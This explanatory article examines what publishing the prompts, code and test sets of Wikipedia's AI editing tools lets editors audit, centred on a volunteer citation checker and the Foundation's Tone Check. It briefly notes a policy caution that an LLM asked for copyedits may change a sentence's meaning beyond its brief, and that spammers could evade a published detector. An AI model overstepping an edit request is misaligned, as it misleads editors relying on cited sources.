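# Publishing the prompts and benchmarks of AI editing tools: what communities can audit and change, and what upkeep costs

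## What can be published about an AI editing tool and what communities can do with it

An AI editing tool uses a machine-learning model to flag, score, suggest, rewrite or translate text that a community maintains. Wikipedia, which volunteers write in more than 300 languages, has tools for most of these jobs. Some estimate whether an edit is vandalism or a sentence lacks a citation. Others propose a link or a short description for an editor to accept, and translation tools draft whole passages. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), in *Wikimedia data for AI*, sort the work into classification, recommendation and text generation. Two of the three researchers work at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects and builds their main software.

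The sorting matters because a wrong flag wastes a minute of a volunteer's time, but a wrong sentence published without review can mislead readers for years.

Some makers of AI editing tools have published the tools' instructions, code, settings or test data, which lets editors who did not build the tools inspect them and sometimes change them. How much editors gain depends on which parts are public and on whether anyone has the skill and authority to act on what they find.

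### One sentence through a tool

Suppose a Wikipedia article contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and was the longest in the country until 1951", with a footnote to a newspaper story. An editor clicks a button to check whether the story supports the claim. A program copies the sentence, downloads the story and strips out the menus and advertisements. It sends the claim and the story to a large language model (LLM) along with a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's text. The model returns a verdict, such as "partly supported", which the program displays beside the footnote. These steps make up the tool's pipeline.

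An outsider who wants to know where a verdict of "partly supported" came from should probably start with the system prompt, because the tool's makers wrote it in ordinary language. It shows what they asked the model to do, such as whether "supported" requires every detail to match or whether the model may use facts it learned in training. Readers can't tell from the prompt alone how closely the model follows these instructions, or whether the published version is the one in use.

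The pipeline code shows what reaches the model. If the program keeps only the opening of a long newspaper story, and the year 1951 appears near the end, the model never receives it, and rewording the prompt won't correct the verdict. The code doesn't show how outside services behave, such as a commercial model on a company's servers or a newspaper site that returns a login page instead of the story.

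Settings are the values that people change most often, such as the name of the model, the score at which a warning appears, and the wikis on which the tool runs. An editor who can see them knows how readily the tool shows warnings on her wiki, but seldom why somebody chose that score.

The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can also be published. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so a critic could test the bridge sentence on exactly the same model next year. She could not easily tell from the weights why the model reached a verdict, and she may not have access to the hardware. Kranen, in *Why every Wikimedian should be a toolmaker*, notes that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 862 gigabytes of memory. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask for models that are both open-source and small enough for the Foundation or the community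 to host.

Training data can reveal that a tool measures something other than its name suggests. One project that Johnson and colleagues list under "vandalism detection" trained models in 47 languages to predict whether other editors would revert an edit. Reverts are a decent stand-in for vandalism, but editors also revert clumsy newcomers and people they disagree with. A reader could spot this mismatch in the data but could not tell from the data how much it affected the model's predictions.

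A benchmark, or test set, is a fixed set of examples with agreed answers, used to measure how often a tool is right. The agreed answers, called the ground truth, usually come from human judges, so others can dispute them. A tool's makers can also rerun the benchmark after each change to see whether anything that worked has broken, which programmers call a regression test. A benchmark doesn't show how the tool performs on sentences unlike those in the set. Johnson and colleagues found few good test sets for editing. Many benchmarks used Wikipedia's text, but almost all of them tested tasks for readers, such as answering questions. One exception, FreshWiki, consists of high-quality articles written mostly after a cut-off date, because a model may have memorised anything older. Publishing a test set carries the same risk, since it can end up in the next model's training data.

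Logs record what the tool did on real pages and what editors did next. They come closest to showing how the tool actually behaves, but they also expose its users' habits. Wikipedia's software can tag an edit to show which tool an editor used. But tool use often goes unreported, according to a 2026 paper by Ashik Ahamed and colleagues that Bayer describes in *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement*, a research column in Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*. Ahamed and colleagues argue that editors have a motive to hide their tool use, since declaring a tool invites blame for its errors.

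Many makers summarize all this in a model card. CTPwiki's *Model card* quotes a study that likens the format to a nutrition label, with sections on training, validation, intended uses and limitations. Before the Foundation's engineers host a model, applicants fill out a form on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public tracker for software work, with its model card, its training data, any test code and the name of the team that will own it. Staff have also discussed putting the cards on a wiki. One of them explained in Wikimedia Phabricator comments that volunteers could then edit a card and argue about it on its talk page. Because a card is the makers' own account, a reader who doubts it needs the material it summarizes.

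### Reading, testing, changing and refusing

People who call a tool "open" may have any of four powers in mind, and a community can hold one without the others.

Reading the instructions is the cheapest. It takes a public page and some patience, and it yields knowledge of what the makers intended.

An editor can test a tool's behaviour without seeing its prompt, as long as she has access to a working version. She could give a commercial system with a secret prompt fifty bridge sentences whose answers she already knows and count the mistakes. Having the prompt would help her choose sentences that make a particular instruction hard to follow. But even if the prompt is public, she can't test the tool without access to the model behind it.

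Changing the tool for everyone takes permission as well as skill. Under a free licence, any programmer may copy the code and run an altered version, but everyone else goes on using the original. Some Wikipedia tools are user scripts, small programs that an editor installs to add functions to the site for her own account. A personal copy of one may be all she wants. For a tool that runs for everybody, somebody has to decide who may edit the shared settings. If those settings are on a wiki page that local administrators can edit, the people who adjust the tool don't need to be programmers.

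A community may not need technical knowledge to refuse a tool or switch it off. *Apply Conf 2022*, Maladiere's notes on a talk about the Foundation's machine-learning models, gives French Wikipedia as an example of a community that can turn off a tool it doesn't want. The notes also describe unusual openness, with public code, work tickets and team chat, but the power to refuse a tool doesn't depend on that openness. In 2025 the Foundation tried out AI-written summaries at the top of articles, then halted the rollout the same month after what Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) calls "immediate and overwhelming backlash". Editors objected to the idea of AI-written summaries, so inspecting the prompt would not have changed their minds.

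The community on Wikimedia Commons, the free media library, took longer to reject the Foundation's Computer-Aided Tagging tool, which suggested labels for what an image depicts. Yihan Yu and David McDonald, whose study Bayer summarises, analysed 595 community comments and interviewed 16 people. They trace the tool's mixed reception and eventual shutdown to seven problems. Among these, contributors disagreed about what a "depicts" label was for, the model's task was badly specified, and the tool gave volunteers little help in evaluating suggestions together. Publishing the model would not have exposed several of these problems, because they lie in how the task was designed.

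### How to tell whether a tool is any good

Three measures recur in arguments about AI editing tools. Suppose human checkers find that 20 of 100 footnoted sentences are unsupported by their sources. The tool gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 24 sentences, including 16 of the 20 that the checkers found unsupported.

Recall is the share of real problems that the tool flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags (8 of 80, or 10%). Precision is the share of flags that are real problems (16 of 24, or 67%). The table adds two variations, one with a higher threshold and one in which errors are rarer.

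| Invented example | Sentences | Unsupported | Flags | Correct flags | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 13 | 12 | 60% | 1% | 92% |
| Threshold 0.5, errors rarer | 1,000 | 20 | 114 | 16 | 80% | 10% | 14% |

Raising the threshold spares editors seven false alarms but lets four more bad sentences through. No calculation can settle whether that is a good trade. A volunteer who patrols for errors might prefer the lower threshold, while one who looks after newcomers might prefer the higher one. This is a reason to publish the threshold and let the people it affects debate it.

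In the bottom row, the tool has the same recall and false positive rate as in the top row, but six in seven of its flags are wrong because only 2% of the sentences are unsupported. Makers who test on a set full of unsupported sentences can therefore honestly report excellent precision for a tool that editors will find a nuisance.

Real figures often give only part of this information. Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Bayer asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to look for errors in each day's featured article on English Wikipedia. Over a month it suggested 56 errors and he confirmed 38, a precision of 68%. The recall is unknown because nobody knows how many errors those articles contained. Bayer's column also describes a trial in Wikipedia's Android app, in which editors saw machine-written short descriptions in 12 languages.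 Of the descriptions they accepted, 90% scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality. That is a respectable result for the model and editors working together, but it excludes the descriptions that editors had already rejected.

### Who decides on Wikipedia

Volunteers in each language edition write that edition's rules through open discussion. When a discussion has run its course, an experienced editor closes it by judging where consensus lies and why. A few dozen people can set rules this way for an encyclopedia that millions read. One discussion that ended in August 2026, on when new accounts gain extra rights, drew 163 comments from 74 people. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that the closer found consensus for one small change and noted that there was little evidence for anything larger.

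The Foundation runs the servers and builds the software, but it doesn't write the articles or set the editions' content rules. An AI tool involves both software and content, since paid staff may train and host the model while volunteers decide what counts as a good edit. Small editions are as free as large ones to set their own rules, but they have far fewer people to do it. Bjork-James reports that the researcher Heather Ford found concern among Wikipedians that generative AI could tip the balance away from human control in editions with few editors.

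In 2025 the Foundation published a three-year AI strategy by Chris Albon and Leila Zia, its heads of machine learning and research. They prioritized tools for moderators over tools that write, reasoning that too much new text would overwhelm the volunteers who check it. The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers* reports that the Foundation prefers open-source models but also relies on open-weight ones, whose code may not be fully open, because its resources are limited. For the same reason, it will not build a large general-purpose model from scratch. Albon and Zia will review the plan every year, or sooner if there is a major breakthrough, according to McKay's *Wikipedia Says It Will Use AI to Empower Editors, Not Replace Them*.

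The compromise means that outsiders can rerun the model but may never see the data it was trained on. In the strategy's public drafting log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Develop and write the AI Strategy Brief FY26-28* (2023), a Foundation researcher recalls that when work on the translation tool began, existing models were either closed or too heavy to host. The language team therefore built a framework that could call outside services, set rules to keep the resulting translation data open, and routed requests through proxies to protect editors' privacy. Once good open models appeared, the team hosted those itself. The resulting service, MinT, covers more than 70 languages that the outside services lack, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*.

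The log is also a small example of publication. Staff invited anyone following the task to comment on what they called "a first bad draft". One colleague pressed them to decide between serving many languages fairly well and serving a few very well, and pointed out that the choice would also affect later maintenance.

*Writing for machine-assisted experiences*, an interface guideline from the Wikimedia Foundation, covers what editors see on screen. It advises designers to consider the data, the model and the application separately and to decide what users need to know about each. Generated text should carry a label that names the type of model and links to its model card. The label is optional for flags and recommendations, and designers should omit it for anything similar to a spellchecker. The guideline also recommends showing confidence scores where appropriate and, for generated text,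 a trail of sources or inputs. It does not ask designers to link to the system prompt. An editor who follows the label's link will find a description of the model, but the instructions that shaped the verdict she is reading may be published elsewhere or not at all.

### What English Wikipedia allows

On 20 March 2026, volunteers on English Wikipedia adopted a policy that bars editors from using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. An editor commenting under Bayer's column put the vote at 45 to 2, while Maiberg reported 40 to 2 in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The policy replaced a narrower, four-month-old guideline against using LLMs to write new articles from scratch, which Willison (2025) quotes.

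Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's stronger rules on AI-generated content, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Previous proposals had failed because editors who agreed that something had to change found each draft too vague or too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026).

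Editors may still use an LLM in two ways. They may have it translate articles from another language's Wikipedia if they follow a separate guideline. They may also ask it for basic copyedits to their own writing, provided that a human reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Three days after the vote, Adair quoted the second exception as covering "refinements", but the text in Boing Boing four days later has the narrower "basic copyedits". This exception comes with a caution that an LLM can go beyond what was asked and change a sentence's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it.

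A small randomised trial reported in Bayer's column suggests the editors set a sensible limit. Thirty-six audiology students in Brazil edited Wikipedia with or without ChatGPT, and reviewers rated 30 of the texts without knowing which students had used it. The students with ChatGPT improved more on language. The researchers found no significant difference in content or references, though a trial this small could easily miss one.

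Whether the policy allows an AI editing tool depends on what the tool does to the text. A tool that flags the bridge sentence is not banned, because it writes nothing. One that offers to fix the sentence's commas fits the copyediting exception if the editor wrote the sentence herself, but one that rewrites the paragraph in a more neutral tone does not. The policy applies only to English Wikipedia, so the same tool may be allowed in one edition and banned in another. The rules also change. In August 2026, Czarking0 and colleagues reported that editors had extended speedy deletion, the procedure for removing pages without a full discussion, to "unambiguously LLM-generated pages".

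### The claims for and against publication

Advocates of publishing a tool's workings expect four benefits: outsiders will find errors that the makers missed, local groups will adapt the tool to their own language and rules, other developers will save work by reusing the code or the test set, and makers will have to answer for differences between what they announced and what their tool does. Each of these can be checked against what happened after earlier releases, such as when a volunteer published the prompt and test set of a Wikipedia citation checker, or when Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their chatbots, Claude and Grok.

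The most mundane objection is upkeep, since publishing a tool does not supply anyone to repair it. Newspaper redesigns break the download step, companies retire models, and a prompt that correctly described English Wikipedia's rules in February 2026 was wrong by April. The Free Law Project also builds AI tools, and its *Model Cards* gives upkeep as a reason for careful documentation, which makes it easier to swap the underlying model without losing track of earlier work. Software can also stay in use long after its maintenance has lapsed. In a mid-2025 research report, the Wikimedia Foundation described asking editors about the risks of the "ongoing lack of maintenance" of FlaggedRevisions, an extension that several Wikipedia editions still rely on to review edits.

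Skill is also scarce. A reviewer needs to be able to read the code, judge the test answers in the right language and find the time, and a small edition may have no such person. Publication can also help spammers evade the tool, since a spammer who knows which phrases trigger a flag can delete them and leave the invented sources in place. Finally, publication may create false assurance, which is harder to see from outside. Editors may trust a tool more because its prompt is public, each assuming that somebody else has read it.

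## A Wikipedia citation checker with a public prompt and test set

Wikipedia's verifiability policy asks editors to cite sources that support what they add. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) lists this as a central concern with chatbot text, because a chatbot can cite a real source for a sentence that the source doesn't support. According to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, the English Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once had AI-written passages citing two real publications, one German and one French. Both were off topic, and the French one dealt with a different organism.

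Some mismatches are obvious from the source's title. Polygnotus (2026), in *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, searched Wikipedia for the titles of papers numbered 1 to 1,000 in the medical database PubMed and had Claude filter the results. A 1975 paper on lorazepam and sexual disorders turned up in an article about a fish. Mismatches are harder to spot when the source is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim, because an editor can find them only by reading the source. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* quotes a check of 178 articles flagged by an AI detector, in which more than two-thirds had this problem.

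AI Source Verification, a user script by the Wikipedia editor Alaexis, does a first check of Wikipedia citations. Its prompt, code and test set are public, and a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation used all three in early 2026.

### Three scripts by volunteers

Phlsph7, another Wikipedia editor, released a simpler script for the same job in July 2023. A user selected a sentence in an article and pasted in the text of its source. An OpenAI model then looked for passages that supported the sentence and quoted them, leaving the judgement to the user. Phlsph7 (2023) warned in *Source Verification AI Assistant* that the model might miss obvious support, and told users to check that the quoted sentences actually appeared in the source.

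The script had a button for copying the prompt, so users could read it. Getting responses inside the script required an OpenAI key, and each query cost up to two cents after a free trial. Anyone without a key could paste the prompt into ChatGPT or Google's Bard instead.

Phlsph7 also published sample results, which show why the warnings are needed. One claim was that Saints Peter and Paul Seminary, before it closed in 1990, was the last high school seminary in Ohio. The model quoted a newspaper sentence calling it the only Roman Catholic high school seminary in the state, which nearly supports the claim but doesn't rule out one run by another church. It also quoted an irrelevant sentence about how hard it was to find priests willing to live with teenagers.

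Polygnotus later wrote a script called AI Source Verification, and Alaexis built the current version on it. When the user opens a sidebar and clicks a footnote, the script fetches the source by itself and shows a verdict of "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported", with an explanation. Alaexis's user page for the script, *AI Source Verification*, lists a choice of models. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini require the user's own API key, while the free choice is an open model hosted by Public AI. Public AI runs such models on computing power from public and private partners, and its *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares the service to a water or electric utility.

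The free option matters for a volunteer tool. In December 2025 Alaexis complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that most of Wikipedia's volunteer-made AI tools required API keys and that this kept their adoption very limited.

The script is a page on Wikipedia. Alaexis put the benchmark results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and gave the underlying dataset to Isaac Johnson, the Foundation researcher. Johnson had opened a public task on Phabricator (T414816) to find out whether software could check Wikipedia's existing citations. He was building his own prototype and test set, so he and Alaexis could compare their work step by step in public comments.

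### From footnote to verdict

The script first works out which claim a footnote is meant to support, which is surprisingly hard. If the sentence about the bridge has one footnote after "1932" and another after "1951", Alaexis's script extracts only the text between them for the second footnote: "and was the longest in the country until 1951". That fragment doesn't mention a bridge. Johnson's prototype takes the whole sentence, so it also checks the second source for the opening date, which the editor never meant that source to support. When a paragraph's only footnote is at the end, Alaexis's script extracts the entire paragraph.

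In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, Johnson saw no obvious way to settle this trade-off except to have a language model isolate the claim. But he noticed that the script saved the surrounding paragraph and, as far as he could tell, didn't send it to the model, so he suggested including it as context.

Alaexis came round to the idea in late March 2026 after encountering a failure recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator. An article said that "she" had appeared on the game show *Countdown*, and the tool returned "not supported" because the model had received nothing to identify her. Phlsph7's page had described the same weakness in 2023, using the novelist Iris Murdoch as an example, and advised users to replace the pronoun with the name. Users of the older script could do that before sending the query. The newer one extracts the claim automatically, which is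 much quicker but gives users no chance to replace the pronoun first.

Next, the script sends the footnote's web address to a proxy, a small server run by Alaexis, which downloads the source page. The script then strips out some of the formatting. When Johnson examined it, it also cut the text at 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words, so the model didn't receive any supporting sentence after that point. Phlsph7's script also had a length limit, but the user pressed a button to trim the text and could first select the relevant part.

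Using a software library with stricter rules for removing clutter, Johnson downloaded the 66 distinct sources that the script had fetched for its benchmark. Seven sites blocked him. For the other 59, excluding sources the script had cut short, the script's text was typically about 30% longer than his. If most of the extra text is menus and legal notices, more than 2,500 of the 12,000 characters in a long source are material that no one would cite.

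Stricter cleaning can remove the publication date or the author's name along with the menus, because they often sit outside the main text. Johnson found that verifying a claim sometimes depends on these details. The script also has limited support for PDFs and can't open printed books or get past paywalls, though the user can paste the text in by hand.

The system prompt then instructs the model to compare the claim with the source and reply in JSON, a strict text format that programs can parse. Judging by Johnson's account of using it, the reply contains a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation. The explanation is probably the most useful part for an editor, because checking a stated reason against the source is much faster than reading the whole source.

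### The stated accuracy

According to the user page, the tool flags about 70% of citations that don't support their claims (its recall) and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of those that do (its false positive rate).

Editors who pick the free model are unlikely to get those figures. The 70% and 15% were Claude's results, the best in the benchmark when Alaexis first announced the results in a Wikimedia Phabricator comment in January 2026. Alaexis described the open models there as "a bit worse but not by much", but by March the user page said that commercial models "significantly outperform" the free option. The free model may have changed in between, since Alaexis had praised the Swiss model Apertus in December and the March page listed Qwen Sea Lion. The user page gives the 70% without naming the model that produced it.

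The January comment gives Claude a "specificity (true negative rate)" of about 70%, which here means the share of bad citations caught. The user page describes the figure this way, and the comment's figures are consistent only if "negative" means a bad citation. Specificity usually means the share of sound items that a tool leaves alone. In that sense, 70% would imply that Claude wrongly flags 30% of sound citations, twice the stated maximum.

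The 70% figure is uncertain because the benchmark is small and bad citations are a minority of it. If it contained 20 bad citations and the tool caught 14, for example, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%. Later models may well do better than those Alaexis tested in January. Because the test set is public, anyone with access to a newer model can check, though a larger set would give a more useful answer.

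### How many flags are right

The tool's precision depends on how common bad citations are. Alaexis reports that roughly one in 20 to one in 50 references checked has a real problem, which suggests calculating precision at rates of 5% and 2%.

If 5% of 1,000 citations are bad, the tool catches 35 of the 50 bad ones. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 950 good ones, or about 143, so an editor sees about 178 flags, of which 35 are correct. If only 2% are bad, the editor sees 161 flags, of which 14 are correct.

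| Assumed share of bad citations | Bad citations per 1,000 | Flags | Real problems flagged | Bad citations missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 161 | 14 | 6 | 9% |
| 5% | 50 | 178 | 35 | 15 | 20% |
| 30% | 300 | 315 | 210 | 90 | 67% |

These rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured the share of bad citations across Wikipedia, and Alaexis's remark can be read in two ways. If one in 20 to one in 50 is the rate at which the tool finds errors, and it misses three in ten, the true share of bad citations would be about 3% to 7%. The table also uses the upper limit of the false positive rate Alaexis reported. If that rate were 10% instead of 15%, precision at a 5% error rate would rise from 20% to 27%.

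The 30% in the last row comes from Walden and Ricci (2026). *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* found that publicly accessible sources failed to support about 30% of the annotated claims in article bodies, at least six times Alaexis's rate. A stricter definition of "support" might explain much of the gap. If so, the tool's recall and false positive rate would probably change too, so the row is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

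At 70% recall and a 15% false positive rate, correct flags outnumber false alarms only when more than about 18% of citations are bad. An editor who runs the tool on a well-kept article will therefore see mostly false alarms, though most flags may be correct on an article that looks machine-written. Alaexis tells users to expect mostly false positives that need manual review, which is honest and a little unusual for a tool's instructions.

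The same arithmetic is a reason not to give the tool more autonomy. The Phabricator task that quotes the check of 178 articles also describes an editor's idea for a bot that would read every retrievable source and tag unsupported passages in articles. If 2% of citations are bad, such a bot would add about ten wrong tags for every right one. Alaexis has also suggested a bot that adds tags or posts on talk pages, but urged caution about an automatic filter for edits because false positives could discourage new editors.

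### The prompt on a different model

The Foundation's product staff initially thought checking citations would need a specialised model, and Johnson leaned the same way at first. He advised them to start with perhaps 20 good and 20 bad examples, and noted that small models trained for such tasks still tended to match or beat LLMs. Alaexis disagreed, having found that general models did a good job.

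Johnson moved closer to Alaexis's view after running his own tests. His prototype used a model with 770 million parameters, and he judged it ineffective. He wanted to try a larger specialised model, but the Foundation's machines needed driver upgrades first. So in the second half of February 2026 he used an outside service to run gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. He gave it Alaexis's system prompt and 37 statements from his own dataset for which he had managed to download the sources and had worked out the answers himself.

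He called the results "initial findings/vibes" and had not calculated any accuracy figures, so they can't be compared with the 70%. The model followed the JSON format except for one missing quotation mark. It did well on citations that didn't support the claim, had mixed results on partial or unclear ones, and was too strict with good ones. Johnson looked into five good citations that it had not accepted.

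In two of the five, the cleaned text lacked a date and the model made a wrong assumption about it. In another two, the model required proof of a minor detail, such as that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. The last depended on whether a few examples in the source justified the word "many" in the article, which Johnson considered borderline. Only the two cases about minor details clearly show that the model was too strict, and he thought a moderator who knew the subject could easily resolve them. The missing dates were a fault in the text he had supplied, so changing models would not have fixed them.

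He also found a fault in gpt-oss-20B's confidence scores. As he understood the design, the score should measure support for the claim, with a high score leading to "supported" and a low one to "not supported". But when the model rejected a claim, it often gave a high score, apparently measuring confidence in the rejection. So a 90 could mean that the source fully backed the claim or that it clearly didn't. An editor reading the verdict beside the score might not notice the problem, but a program that sorted or filtered citations by score would put some of the worst ones among the best.

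Johnson proposed asking the model for only the number and having the program derive the verdict from it. Anyone could make that change to a public prompt in a few minutes, then rerun the benchmark to check for regressions.

He could have found the odd numbers by using the finished tool, but the prompt let him run the same instructions on a model that Alaexis's script didn't offer, with sources he had cleaned differently. That helped him trace each mistake to the instructions, the source text or the model.

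### What counts as support

Johnson and Alaexis agreed about most of the engineering but had more trouble with the answers in the test sets, because many sources support only part of a claim.

Johnson's sample includes the claim that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed with A&M Records in 1989. He counted four components: the band signed with A&M, it did so in 1989, A&M is a major label, and Soundgarden was a grunge band and among the first to make such a deal. A source might confirm the signing and the year but not mention other grunge bands, or describe the deal as a first for grunge but leave out the year. The first 50 claims he examined averaged 4.5 components, and a few that listed awards or acting roles had more than ten.

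Johnson suspected that many editors would accept a source showing that the band signed with A&M in 1989 and that this was unusual, and would let other sources cover the rest. A model that checks the sentence piece by piece could reasonably flag much of it as unsupported. Those flags would follow the written rule but could still overwhelm editors with noise.

Alaexis used "partially supported" for any case that fitted neither "supported" nor "not supported". Usually the text made several claims and the source backed only some of them. In the article on immigration to the United States, for instance, one source didn't support a phrase about the lowest three-year increase in decades. Alaexis also remembered cases in which Wikipedia stated as fact something the source had hedged or attributed to someone else.

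Johnson used a different standard for at least some claims. One sentence said that future missions might coat spacecraft walls with paints made from radiation-resistant fungi. The source discussed such paints in connection with space travel, but he found nothing in it about future missions. He marked the citation "no" because the editor seemed to have added her own idea, and Wikipedia bans original research. Under Alaexis's rule, the claim looks "partially supported".

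Either answer is defensible, but a benchmark that merged the two datasets would score identical model behaviour as right on one row and wrong on another. The choice also changes how common bad citations appear to be. Johnson's first 51 judgements covered citations added by people with fewer than ten edits. About 30% of the sources fully supported the claim, 25% partly supported it and 25% didn't support it. The remaining fifth were in other languages or wouldn't open properly. Among the citations in the first three groups, roughly 31% were bad if only unsupported claims count, and more than 60% were bad if partly supported claims count too.

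Because the labels and the reasons for them are public, other editors can at least see this disagreement and argue about it. They could not have seen it from a single published accuracy figure. Paying people to label examples, as some other projects do, would not remove the problem either, since someone still has to tell the labellers how to judge borderline cases.

### How many citations it can reach

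The model can check only the citations that reach it, however accurate it is. Johnson measured how many never reach it, using 300 English Wikipedia edits from December 2025 that were tagged as adding a reference.

Eight of the revisions no longer existed. Another 41 had no usable pair of claim and web address. In 20 of these, the citation had no link, often because the source was a book. In 13 more, the editor seemed to have only moved an existing citation, and in eight, the footnote was in a table or somewhere else without a clear claim. That left 251 pairs. When Johnson requested the sources, 192 pages appeared to load, 46 returned an error, mostly because the site refused the request, and 13 never responded.

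Johnson estimated that another 10% or so looked like successful page loads but were paywalls, abstracts without the full paper, or pages whose text his program couldn't extract. He concluded that almost 50% of citations drop out before a model can assess them. His rounded rates for each stage multiply out to a loss of a little over 40%, so "almost 50%" may be slightly too high. He expected the losses to grow as more sites block automated visitors in response to AI companies.

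In December 2025, editors using VisualEditor, Wikipedia's word-processor-like editing screen, made 78,460 edits that added a citation to the English edition. Johnson halved that number to estimate that about 40,000 edits a month, or nearly one a minute, could be assessed. The estimate leaves out edits made in wikitext, the site's markup language, so the full number would be higher.

If a Foundation tool matched the accuracy Alaexis reported, and 2% to 5% of those citations were bad, it would produce 6,400 to 7,100 flags a month, of which 560 to 1,400 would be correct. New editors' citations appear to be bad much more often, so a larger share of flags would be correct if the tool were limited to newcomers. However, its false alarms would then go to the people most likely to give up editing because of one.

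In February, Johnson and the product staff were weighing whether to show newcomers a warning as they added a citation or give patrollers, the volunteers who review other people's edits, a filter for edits that failed the check. One product manager told Johnson that checking references was among the more time-consuming parts of reviewing, especially for drafts of new articles, which may have dozens of footnotes. Patrollers also have the experience to dismiss a mistaken flag.

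### Keeping the script running

Alaexis's script operated on a much smaller scale. In early February 2026 its proxy received 20 to 30 requests a day, and Alaexis wasn't sure that all of them were genuine. On 7 March the script had 14 active users.

Johnson asked whether users could donate records of their checks to help build a larger test set. Alaexis thought that asking each user to opt in would yield hardly any data, and proposed recording the article, footnote, source, verdict and confidence by default, without usernames and with a notice in the tool. Users' own opinions of the verdicts would be more valuable but harder to collect, because users have left the page by the time they have investigated a flagged citation.

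The recording started in February and broke on the 22nd. Alaexis noticed in early March that nothing had gone into the database since then, and fixed it on 3 March. Losing more than a week of data was particularly annoying because usage had been growing.

Two days later the whole script stopped working. User scripts had been able to contact any outside address, but the Foundation restricted this after a security incident on Meta-Wiki, the site where Wikimedia's communities coordinate. It tried to exempt the addresses that existing scripts needed, but missed Alaexis's proxy.

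Wikimedia Phabricator's *CSP blocks access to publicai-proxy.alaexis.workers.dev; breaks citation verification userscript* (2026) records the repair. Alaexis reported the fault on 6 March and wrote that all requests went through the proxy. Foundation staff allowed the proxy's address the same day, but this only partly restored the script, because it also contacted Anthropic and OpenAI directly, which Alaexis had forgotten. Although the code was public, the error in Alaexis's description was found only because the script broke. Staff added the missing addresses within a few days, which also repaired Phlsph7's scripts.

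Polygnotus, who had also had several scripts fail, wanted the Foundation to reverse the restriction, arguing that a developer who constantly tries new services can't wait for approval of each one. A staff member replied that the old arrangement had been a very high risk that people had grown used to. Both had a point. Moving the proxy to the Foundation's own volunteer servers would not have resolved the dispute, because the rules there forbid relaying traffic to other sites.

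Some pages also exceeded the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Alaexis gave the example of a think-tank report on Boko Haram, which by a rough count should have fitted into a window of about 65,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The failure is odd because the script used to cut sources at 12,000 characters, which is only about 3,000 tokens of English. Perhaps it no longer did so. Alaexis hadn't had time to investigate.

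A version run by the Foundation could reach far more people than a user script, and Alaexis welcomed the prospect. By early March a second researcher had joined Johnson, and they had chosen open models with about 4 billion to 397 billion parameters to compare, hoping to learn how small a model would work well enough. The Foundation was also preparing to host a related model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on its own machines, and on 6 April Alaexis suggested another use for such hosting.

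Less public information is available after that. In October 2026, 林 reported an interview with Lebleu, a co-founder of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup. Lebleu mentioned a fellow volunteer's AI tool that helps find citations that don't match their claims, and said it still makes mistakes. 林 doesn't name the tool.

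## Tone checking on Wikipedia: local settings and the limits of written rules

Alaexis's citation checker runs on a prompt that any editor can read, but Tone Check, which the Wikimedia Foundation built into Wikipedia's editing screen, has no prompt. It uses BERT, a small language model better suited to classifying text than writing it. Engineers trained the model on passages that editors had marked as promotional or biased, so nobody wrote out what it should flag. Editors can still read the code around the model, change some settings and grade its answers.

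Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should describe a subject without praising or condemning it. The Wikimedia Foundation's tone-checking tool was called Peacock Check until May 2025, after the editors' term "peacock words" for words like "iconic". The Foundation's *Tone Check* gives the reason for building it. Of the edits in which newcomers and other people with few edits added content, 56% contained at least one word from a list of peacock terms. Other editors reverted 22% of the edits containing these words, about seven percentage points more than edits without them. The words may not explain the whole gap, since people who write advertisements tend to break other rules too.

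### From old disputes to a score

When Wikipedia editors find a gushing article, they often put a warning template at the top, and someone later tones down the text and removes the template. The engineers drew examples of biased and acceptable text from this history. Their work log, the Wikimedia Foundation's *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal*, also explains that they couldn't use templates to test the model because most templates apply to a whole article and they needed individual edits.

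They searched for edits that someone had reverted with a comment mentioning the neutrality policy or related jargon, and set about removing those that had only added a reference or changed a template. They took examples of good edits from experienced users who had worked on the same articles, and kept to edits of a single passage so that length wouldn't reveal which edits were good.

Staff also asked volunteers which terms and templates their wikis used for this kind of problem. Three replied on Wikimedia Phabricator that some languages hardly distinguish peacock words from weasel words (vague attributions such as "some people say") or from neutrality problems in general. A model trained on those labels will learn a slightly different definition of bias in each language.

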